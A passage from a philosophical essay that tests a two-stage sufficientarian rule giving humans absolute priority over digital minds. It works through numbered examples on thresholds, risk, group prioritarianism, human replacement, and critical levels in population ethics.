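They also show that a formula can capture Davies's point about large benefits by adding a fixed penalty for each person below the line. Suppose we square the shortfalls in the second column of the table. Equal shares then score 10 plus ten penalties, and saving eight people scores 50 plus two penalties, so any penalty above 5 favours saving the eight. If we rescale the three-person example so that 5 is enough there as well, the rule favours 9, 8 and 8 unless the penalty is above 34. A penalty between 5 and 34 therefore gives the intuitive answer in both examples.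 But Cato and Chung prove that any such penalty creates a jump at the threshold, and they point out that choosing its size to get the right answer begs the question.

They consider discontinuity a real drawback because nobody can measure welfare precisely. The two-stage rule has this problem whichever version of stage one it uses. If a doctor records a patient's welfare as 20 when its true level is 19.9, the error may redirect a large part of the economy.

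However, prospect utilitarianism wouldn't protect humans. With 1,000 units, 10,000 digital minds and a threshold of 20 for everyone, it would give two units to each of 500 digital minds, bringing them to the threshold, and leave every human with nothing. Not all sufficientarians want to save the eight, either. Cato, unlike Chung, thinks equal shares can be acceptable or even better in lifeboat cases.

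### Knight's four objections

Knight accepts for the sake of argument that a threshold matters, and objects only to giving absolute priority to those below it. Each of Knight's cases compares two outcomes, with the threshold set at 100. Absolute priority always requires the outcome in the last column.

| What absolute priority ignores | Outcome it rejects | Outcome it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benefits | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
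| Number of beneficiaries | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Hard workers at 200, idlers at 99 | Hard workers at 100, idlers at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 |

All four problems get worse when the resources would otherwise go to digital minds. In the worked example with 1,000 units and 100 digital minds, suppose each human has 20 units, but an illness keeps one of them at 19 points. A treatment that adds the missing point would use 500 units, half of all resources. This would leave the digital minds with 300 units instead of 800, lowering each of them from 80 points to 30. The rule requires the treatment, so the patient gains one point and the digital minds lose 5,000 in total.

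Crisp would exempt trivial benefits from absolute priority. Knight, citing Nils Holtug, objects that this only moves the sudden jump in weight, because a minute increase in the size of a benefit could then raise its weight from almost nothing to more than that of any gain above the threshold. The exemption also depends on how doctors divide a treatment. If a tenth of a point is trivial but a full point is not, an operation worth one point has absolute priority, but ten injections worth a tenth of a point each do not.

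The second objection concerns the 10,000 digital minds at −5, each of which half a unit would lift out of misery. The 500 units could help 1,000 of them, but the two-stage rule requires using those units to raise the patient from 19 to 20 first. If a software fault caused the misery and one unit of work would fix it in all 10,000 copies, the rule would still delay the repair for as long as that unit could bring the patient any closer to 20.

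Crisp also discusses the view that the number of beneficiaries matters less the better off they are. That would stop the chocolates from outweighing pain relief, but it wouldn't justify making these digital minds wait, because they are much worse off than the patient.

The third objection is less clear-cut. Suppose a human deliberately burns down their house every year, and each rebuild takes 100 units that would have given digital workers 1,000 points. Most people would support rebuilding the house once, but fewer would support it the fifth time. Knight thinks responsibility should count alongside need, because making help depend entirely on good behaviour would abandon people who make serious mistakes.

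But Knight's hard workers and idlers started with the same abilities, and either group could easily have lived like the other. A digital mind that a company built to work tirelessly may never have had that choice. If diligence alone earned a larger share, the company could also increase its products' claims by making them more diligent. Digital workers' contributions can still matter to whether cooperation is fair, without any judgement about who is more virtuous.

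Knight's last objection is a particular problem for the impartial half of the rule. Suppose the patient's treatment requires moving computing power from half of the digital minds to the other half. Without the treatment, all 100 digital minds are at 80 and the patient is at 19. With it, fifty are at 155, fifty are at 5, and the patient is at 20. An egalitarian second stage would favor the first outcome, but it never applies because the first stage already settles the choice. Adding a fairer principle above the threshold therefore can't answer this objection.

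### When the guarantee absorbs everything

Each of Knight's cases involves a single choice, but a government has to make such choices repeatedly. Widerquist argues that sufficientarians trust their judgements about chocolates and pain relief because they consider each choice in isolation. As in the speed-limit example, sacrifices that each seem too trivial to count can add up to the loss of everything above the threshold.

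Here is a simple model of how this could happen under the two-stage rule. After the ten humans have received their 200 units, rare diseases still leave a total shortfall of 10 points, and each further 100 units of medical spending halves it. After 800 more units, the shortfall is about 0.04 points. The last 100 units reduced it by about 0.04 points, but would have given the digital minds 1,000 points. Since halving never brings the shortfall to zero, stage one uses all the resources and the digital minds get nothing.

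One response is to guarantee income and leave illness out. Widerquist thinks a follower of John Rawls could do this, because Rawls's principle divides the proceeds of cooperation. A sufficientarian can't do it so easily, since pain matters to welfare whether poverty or disease causes it, and pain relief is Crisp's example. But the restriction is easier to defend if the guarantee is meant to stop digital minds from outbidding humans for food, housing and ordinary medical care, because a rare disease that nobody can cure cheaply, though a misfortune, isn't a result of that outbidding.

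Another response is that spending above the threshold produces growth and research, which later help people below it. This is a good reason not to spend everything on medicine today. But it doesn't give digital minds much security, because they would get resources only while giving them resources was the best way to reduce human shortfalls. If growth made a new treatment possible, resources would be diverted from them to fund that too.

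### What "guarantee" means under risk

No government can be certain that everyone will have enough next year, so the rule needs a way to judge risky policies. It could use each human's expected welfare, which is the average of their possible welfare levels weighted by probability. Or it could use the human shortfall in each possible outcome, averaged in the same way.

Expected welfare is a poor test of whether everyone reaches the threshold. Suppose a government has the 200 units needed to bring ten humans to a threshold of 20, but holds a lottery that gives five of them 40 units each and the other five nothing. Before the draw, everyone has an expected welfare of 20, so everyone passes. Judging each possible outcome instead shows a total shortfall of 100, because five people get nothing whoever wins.

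Adler and colleagues take the second approach and compare how far people are above the threshold only if two policies have the same expected shortfall. They point out that even a very unlikely shortfall is a major concern under this method, but not under prioritarianism.

Absolute priority, like the safety margin for humans, puts no lower limit on that concern. If every human were otherwise certain to have enough, the rule would forbid a power station that raised 100 digital minds from 80 to 160 points each if it carried a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident that lowered a human's score by one point. Almost anything worth building carries a risk of this size, so stage two would hardly ever affect a decision.

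Economists usually rank risky policies by expected utility. They score each outcome with a single number, average the scores by probability and choose the policy with the highest average. Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking can use expected utility while also giving absolute priority to people below the threshold in every outcome and satisfying strong Pareto where there is no risk. The conflict arises because expected utility needs a single number for each outcome and, as the worked example showed, such numbers cannot represent a lexical ranking. Expected utility still works separately above and below the threshold.

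One way to avoid the conflict is to apply strong Pareto only below the threshold. Adler and colleagues show that if the ranking must also be continuous and meet a few other conditions, it has to minimise expected shortfalls, possibly with extra weight for deep ones, and ignore all gains above the threshold. Counting the people below the threshold also fits expected utility, and it ignores those gains too. The corresponding change to the two-stage rule would be to delete stage two. Stage one covers only humans, so digital minds would then not count at all, however badly off they were.

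Absolute priority can forbid a gamble that is in everyone's interest in advance. Suppose all humans and digital minds can either have 20 points each for certain or share a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 each and a 1% chance of 19 each. The gamble gives everyone an expected 99.19 points and leaves everyone equally well off whatever happens, but the rule still forbids it. Adler and colleagues prove that any view with absolute priority in every outcome must sometimes forbid a shared gamble that raises everyone's expected welfare. Their version of prioritarianism also forbids some such gambles, but square-root priority would allow this one.

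A guarantee that people could keep would have to tolerate some risk. For example, a government could promise that nobody's chance of falling below the threshold in a given year will exceed one in a thousand, and that it will help anyone who falls below it. The limit would have to cover all its policies together, since a thousand policies that each add a one-in-a-million risk would together reach it. This promise is no longer absolute, because it lets gains to digital minds justify a small chance of human deprivation.

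### Weights, budgets and floors

Knight suggests replacing absolute priority with a strong but finite weight on bringing people to the threshold. But in the first of Knight's cases, a weight of 101 on points below the threshold still requires both people to be at 100, the result Knight wants to avoid. Anyone who holds the weighted view also has to choose a particular weight and justify it, which absolute priority doesn't require.

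Digital minds make the choice harder, because no fixed weight suits every case. The treatment that raised a human from 19 to 20 took 5,000 points from digital minds, so it would be ruled out under any weight below 5,000. But if digital minds could one day gain 10,000 points from a single unit, even a weight of 5,000 would mean giving it to them over a starving human who needed it for food. Engineers can keep making digital minds more efficient, so a weight that was generous when a legislature chose it could become too low to protect humans. This is the best reason to keep some absolute priority in the rule.

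A cap on spending limits the cost without that weakness. Knight notes that Rawls may have had something similar in mind when he suggested that society's other essential expenses limit the share it can spend on health. A cap on each person's costs would be unfair to people who are expensive to help. With a cap of 25 units each, the disabled human who gains half a point per unit would reach only 12.5 points. A shared budget of 250 units for all ten humans costs no more and works better, because it can give that person 40 units and the other nine 20 each, with 30 left over.

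The budget could have absolute priority, and human needs beyond it could have a finite weight. If that weight is 1,000, the 500-unit treatment doesn't get priority when it raises someone from 19 to 20, because 1,000 weighted points are less than 5,000. It does get priority when it raises someone from 2 to 20, because that counts as 18,000. If digital minds later become vastly more efficient, expensive treatments may lose their priority, but humans keep the budget for food, housing and ordinary care. Patients denied treatment under this rule would still be below the threshold, so the government shouldn't claim to have given everyone enough.

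A budget doesn't help digital minds when resources are very scarce. If there are only 150 units, humans still take everything. The floor against suffering would help the most miserable digital minds, but giving it absolute priority would bring back Widerquist's problem in a worse form. If there were always some digital misery left to relieve, even with ever more resources needed to relieve it, humans would never get anything. The floor therefore needs its own budget, or a requirement to use the adequate remedy that takes the fewest resources, such as pausing a mind.

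If meeting human needs has a limited cost, these details are unimportant in a rich enough world, which could afford that cost many times over. A budget of 250 units is a quarter of an economy of 1,000 units but only 0.025% of an economy of a million. In the rare-disease example, however, a larger economy wouldn't help digital minds at all. After 1,000 units of medical spending, the total human shortfall would be below a hundredth of a point, and absolute priority would still direct all remaining resources to reducing it further.

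## Changing numbers of humans and digital minds

Stage one adds up the shortfalls of all humans. If there are no humans, the total is zero, so a world without humans satisfies the guarantee as fully as a world where every human has enough. Stage two then decides between the two worlds. In the worked example, total welfare is 8,200 points with the ten humans and 10,000 without them. If stage two picks the greatest sum, the rule ranks the world without humans higher, even though it is meant to protect them.

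### The empty world

Stage one itself ranks a world with no humans above any world in which someone falls short of a good enough life. If billions of people have wonderful lives and one person is at 19.9, that outcome ranks below having no humans at all, however badly off the digital minds are.

Ordinary sufficientarianism has the same difficulty, which Paula Casal calls the "empty world" objection. Zameska (*The Sufficientarian Alternative*, 2020) defends a version that first minimises the number of people below the threshold, and accepts that an empty world is better than one where people have just less than enough. Zameska prefers this implication to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of extremely happy people.

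Kyllönen discusses a similar objection from Robert Huseby, in which two lizards basking in the sun rank above billions of joyful people plus one person slightly below the threshold. Kyllönen replies that the practical lesson is to help that one person, not to favor the lizards. This reply is reasonable as long as nobody can replace humanity with lizards. But replacing humanity with digital minds might be possible, and a government that followed the ranking would do it.

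Some philosophers don't think extinction is bad in itself. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, favours the view that extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Knutsson goes further and holds that adding beings never makes things better in itself. On either view, it isn't a defect that the guarantee is met if no humans exist. But many people who want to stop digital minds from crowding humans out presumably also want humans to exist in the future.

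### Dying out without anyone being killed

When one of the ten humans dies of old age and nobody is born in their place, 20 units become free. Those units would have given a new human 20 points of welfare, but they give digital minds 200. Total welfare rises by 180 each time this happens, until no humans are left.

Person-affecting views would not prevent this. They hold that morality is about making people happy rather than creating happy people, so nobody has a duty to create happy digital minds. But the freed units can go to digital minds that already exist. On a simple person-affecting view, the human who is never born loses nothing, so the comparison is 200 points against zero instead of 200 against 20.

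Living humans may care a great deal about having successors, and stage two counts that interest. But ending the human line gains a total of 1,800 points, so each of the ten humans would have to value its continuation at more than 180 points, nine times their whole welfare, to outweigh that gain. Stage one offers more protection if a good enough life includes the chance to have children, because a ban on births would then deny people such a life. But a government could still make parenthood less attractive, for example by promoting charming digital companions, and let the population fall without depriving anyone of the choice.

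Killing is different, at least if the threshold applies to whole lives. On the earlier figures, a good enough life adds up to 1,600 points. Someone killed halfway through it has only 800, and stage one counts the other 800 as a shortfall. But killing the woman who already had 1,800 points at sixty would create no shortfall. Yearly checks otherwise suit the guarantee better, but they handle killing worse because they leave out people who have died. Killing someone in poverty would lower the total shortfall. The rule therefore needs a separate right not to be killed.

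Digital minds need that right as well. Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to erase obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware, which could mean huge numbers of short lives. If dying young is a serious deprivation for a mind that could have lived long, these minds would have an especially strong claim to more time. Yet a second stage that maximizes total welfare treats one mind running for a year and twelve equally happy minds running for a month each as equally good.

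### Why most theories of value accept replacement

Choosing a different standard for stage two wouldn't help much. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries who together need the same resources as the human and each have 100 times the human's well-being. The table gives the result under several theories, with the human's well-being set at 1.

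| Theory | Value of one human | Value of ten super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average well-being | 1 | 100 |
| Square-root priority | 1 | 100 |
| Total above a level of 0.5 | 0.5 | 995 |
| Well-being capped at the human level | 1 | 10 |

The last row is the most surprising. Even if well-being beyond that of the best human life added no value, ten beings at that level would count for more than one. If each replacement is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the best world contains only super-beneficiaries.

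Hong assumes that only well-being has value and that we should bring about the best outcome. People who reject either assumption may have other reasons to preserve humanity. Hong doesn't dismiss those reasons but wants a defence that doesn't depend on them. Hong also sets aside doubt about whether AI systems can have well-being. Such doubt would make human survival easier to justify.

Strict person-affecting views avoid the conclusion because a replacement benefits nobody who would otherwise have existed. Hong objects that they do so by making any two populations with different members impossible to compare. These views also give no more reason to create a human than to create a super-beneficiary.

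### Priority for groups

Hong's alternative gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. If H is the total well-being of humans and S that of super-beneficiaries, the value of an outcome is

g(H) + g(S),

where g rises ever more slowly, like the functions that prioritarians apply to individuals. Hong motivates this with cases such as a choice between a reserve that saves the polar bears and a shopping mall that slightly benefits a larger number of much better-off humans. Many people would save the bears even though the mall produces more well-being.

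Suppose g is the square root and super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit as humans do. If humans get x% of all resources, the value is √x + √(1,000(100 − x)). This is highest when super-beneficiaries have 1,000 times as many resources as humans, which leaves humans about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, the human share is 0.01%, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If g is a logarithm instead, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

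Using the square-root version as stage two would partly repair the rule. In the worked example, digital minds are ten times as efficient, so the ideal human share is an eleventh of the resources, or about 91 units. The ten humans already have 200 from stage one, so they get nothing more. If numbers can change, the best outcome has about 91 points of human welfare, which could mean four people at about 23 each or one person at 91, so humanity would shrink but not disappear. Copying digital minds makes no difference, because only each group's total counts.

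The repair fails if digital minds become more efficient while resources stay the same. If they produce 1,000 points per unit, the ideal human share of 1,000 units is about one unit. Stage one doesn't allow a human to have so little, so the choice is between one human with 20 units, which scores about 994, and no humans, which scores 1,000. With a million units in total, the human share would support about fifty people with 20 units each.

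Hong also holds that populations containing different groups are incomparable, partly to deny that we have any reason to create super-beneficiaries. If an extinct humanity no longer counts as a group, this principle prevents the theory from condemning human extinction. But Hong's treatment of history suggests that an extinct humanity would still count. In Hong's theory, how well the ancient Egyptians lived can affect whether we should give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to an equally well-off non-Egyptian. Hong accepts this because it also explains why we might owe reparations to a group whose members are no longer worse off. If past welfare counts, however, priority would initially go to digital minds, because humanity starts with the well-being of everyone who has ever lived and the first digital minds start with almost none.

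Much also depends on how we divide individuals into groups. If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if there is only one group, it comes close to utilitarianism. Hong suggests choosing divisions that explain large differences in well-being, but leaves the details open. Digital minds could differ from each other more than a human differs from a cat, so it isn't obvious that they form one group. If there were a thousand digital groups, each a thousand times as efficient as humans, the square-root formula would give humans about a millionth of all resources, instead of the thousandth they would get if there were only one such group.

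Hong concedes that following the theory can mean neglecting the masses. Suppose a few royals live splendidly while an astronomical number of people have lives barely worth living. Under the theory, creating one more royal with a merely acceptable life could matter more than doubling everyone else's well-being. Humans could be in the royals' position if digital minds with poor lives became numerous enough.

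### When a birth makes things worse

Stage one counts against births even more than stage two does. Suppose a child has a 99% chance of a life at 60 and a 1% chance of a life at 10. If stage one averages the shortfall over the possible outcomes, the birth adds 0.1 to the total shortfall. The likely good life can't offset this, however good it is, because gains above the threshold matter only when shortfalls are equal. Since nearly every child has some chance of falling short, nearly every birth counts as making things worse.

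The exceptions are births that prevent larger shortfalls among other people. A last generation might grow old with too few nurses and farmers, unless digital minds did the work. Suppose the last ten humans would have a total shortfall of 30 points, and each new generation of ten adds an expected shortfall of 1 point. Then stopping now is better than continuing for more than thirty generations. If humanity will end with a deprived last generation anyway, ending sooner is better under stage one.

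Zameska argues that people brought into existence below the threshold have a reasonable complaint. This helps block an argument by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who reaches the repugnant conclusion by repeatedly adding slightly worse-off people and then sharing welfare equally. Zameska's sufficientarian can accept these steps until welfare falls to the threshold, then reject any that would take it lower. The complaint is convincing when a child was certain to lack enough, but much less so when a child who ends up without enough had a 99% chance of a very good life.

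A better approach is to treat the guarantee as a claim that people have once they exist, not as a reason to prevent them from existing. A child whose life fell short of good enough would have first claim on help, but a small risk of falling short wouldn't count against the birth. Similarly, a country that promises every child a place at school doesn't break its promise when more children are born, provided it builds more schools. There would still be a strong reason not to create a child whose life was bound to be miserable.

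### The level at which adding someone is neutral

Economists often use a critical level to rank populations of different sizes. This is the welfare level at which adding one person, without affecting anyone else, leaves the outcome as good as before. Total utilitarians set the critical level at zero, the welfare of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

Bossert and colleagues (2021) prove that absolute priority and strong Pareto require a constant critical level to be at or above the threshold. To see why, suppose the threshold were 20 and the critical level were 15.

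1. Start with one person at 10. Adding someone at 15 makes no difference, so adding someone at 18 is an improvement.
2. Absolute priority means that this improvement decides the matter whatever happens above the threshold. So three people at 10, 18 and 30 are better off as a society than three people at 10, 25 and 30.
3. But the second society differs from the first only in that one person has risen from 18 to 25. By strong Pareto, the second is better, which is a contradiction.

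The critical level can be higher than the threshold. In that case, adding someone whose welfare is between the two makes things worse, even though that person has enough.

Setting the threshold at a good enough life avoids the repugnant conclusion for humans, because a vast population with lives barely worth living would have a vast shortfall. But it leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with lives worth living. With a threshold of 20, one new person at −5 adds 25 points of shortfall, while 26 new people at 19 add 26, so adding the one person ranks as better. The rankings that Bossert and colleagues study avoid both conclusions only if the threshold is zero and the critical level is above zero. A life at zero is hardly good enough, so this solution doesn't work for the human guarantee.

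The theorem constrains the critical level for digital minds less, because they have no threshold under the two-stage rule. It can be zero or any other value. If stage two adds up everyone's welfare, humans have no critical level. Adding a human at 19.9 makes things worse and adding one at 20 makes things better, with no neutral point between them. The rule satisfies absolute priority and strong Pareto by violating the theorem's third assumption.

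Setting the critical level at 20 for humans and leaving it at zero for digital minds would restore the neutral point, but stage two would no longer be impartial, because a new digital mind at 1 would add a point while a new human at 20 would add nothing. A critical level of 20 for everyone would be fairer and would discourage mass copying. The 10,000 digital minds at 0.8 in the earlier example would count as a loss of 192,000 points. But it wouldn't stop replacement, because a human at 20 would add nothing and still use resources worth 200 points to existing digital minds.

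Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, use "threshold" to mean a margin between the totals of two populations, not a level at which a person has enough. They calculate each total by adding up how far each person is above or below the critical level, and rank one population above another of a different size only if its total exceeds the other's by that margin. Otherwise the two may be incomparable.

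Such a margin could slow replacement. With a critical level of zero, letting one human go without a successor raises the total by 180. A fixed margin of 500 would leave that step undecided, but removing all ten humans would raise the total by 1,800 and count as better. A margin of 200 per person of difference in population size would leave both changes undecided. However, there is no margin between populations of equal size, so if a new digital mind takes each human's place, the outcome with the larger total counts as better.

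### Humans alive now, and humans born later

The guarantee would take the fewest resources if it covered only people alive when it begins. It would never give us a reason to oppose births, and without life extension it would need no resources after little more than a century. But a child born the day after it began would have no protection. Her older sister would be guaranteed food, while she would have to outbid digital minds for it. If their parents had just enough for themselves, they would fall short by feeding her. Shulman and Bostrom note that caring only about existing people would also give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, a conclusion most people find unacceptable.

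A guarantee for everyone who will ever live avoids this unfairness and can also cover people whose existence depends on which policies we choose. Kyllönen describes a notion of harm on which an act harms someone if it leaves them below a threshold, even if they wouldn't otherwise have existed. But absolute priority for an endless series of future humans could leave nothing for digital minds. Suppose all resources come from a stock of 100,000 units. Ten humans and their successors, together using 200 units a year, would exhaust it in 500 years, so stage one would reserve all of it for them. The other way to prevent shortfalls would be for the ten humans to have no successors.

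A guarantee that begins at birth seems better than either. It covers each generation as it arrives, and earlier generations could keep a limited reserve for later ones. But it doesn't ensure that there will be later generations. That would also require a minimum human population.

Kyllönen proposes something similar for all species. Conservation biologists often define a minimum viable population as one with more than a 95% chance of surviving for 100 years. Kyllönen adapts this idea by asking how many members a population needs for each of them to flourish, since many animals need mates, friends and other social ties. The last few humans would have little choice of partner and might struggle to keep their languages alive. Stage one could count these losses, but it would no longer apply once the last human had died. A minimum population requirement that still applied then would have to rest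 on a separate value, such as the continuation of humanity. Kyllönen allows adding such values.

Biological survival would be a very low standard for setting a minimum number of humans. Kyllönen quotes the philosopher Freya Mathews, who criticises conservationists for aiming at populations in the low thousands for other species while accepting billions of humans. Digital minds could apply the same standard to humans. A minimum of a billion people would be affordable in a rich enough world. Giving each person $30,000 a year would take 30% of today's output, but only 0.03% of the output of an economy a thousand times larger.

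Nobody should have to give birth to maintain the minimum population. The state could instead reserve enough resources for a billion people, offer generous support to anyone who wants children, and ban digital minds and their owners from paying people to stay childless. If people still chose to have too few children, the population would fall below the minimum, but not because digital minds had made raising children unaffordable.

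### Limits on both sides

The human population can also grow, and under the rule every new human has absolute priority over digital minds. In the worked example, fifty humans would use all 1,000 units. A population growing by 1% a year would increase from ten to fifty in about 160 years. Longer lifespans would also increase the population. If they rose from 80 to 800 years while annual births stayed constant, it would eventually be ten times as large.

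Humans could therefore take the whole surplus by having children, much as digital minds could take it by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom justify limits on digital reproduction by asking what limits we would accept if humans could reproduce as quickly. The same test should apply to human reproduction. The human population grows slowly enough that we would have decades of warning, so strict limits on births aren't needed now, but we can't promise both a share of the surplus to digital minds and priority to any number of future humans.

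If humans shared one budget, growth in their population would reduce what each person was guaranteed. A budget fixed at 250 units could support twelve people at 20 points each, but fifteen at only about 16.7. Everyone's guarantee would fall together, so children born later would have the same protection as everyone else. The lower guarantee would be a serious loss, and a good reason to let the budget grow with the economy, but a shared budget would stop one side from taking resources from the other without limit as it expanded.

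Limits on digital minds have to cover turnover as well as numbers. A quota of 100 running minds would allow 1,200 lives a year if owners erased and replaced every mind each month. Requiring owners to deposit enough money to fund a long life for each mind, with no refund for erasing it early, would remove the financial advantage of treating minds as disposable. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve protections for humans and animals, including when they design their successors. Enforcement would then depend less on humans, who may be too slow and too few to do it alone.

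Such limits have a drawback for people who value the creation of good new lives. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these people may see a failure to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe, because most of the future's possible value would be lost. By contrast, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that the stronger claims of enhanced "posthumans" would give humans a reason not to create them. Even with a limit on numbers, existing digital minds could use extra hardware to run faster, so much of the value that copying would produce could go to them instead.
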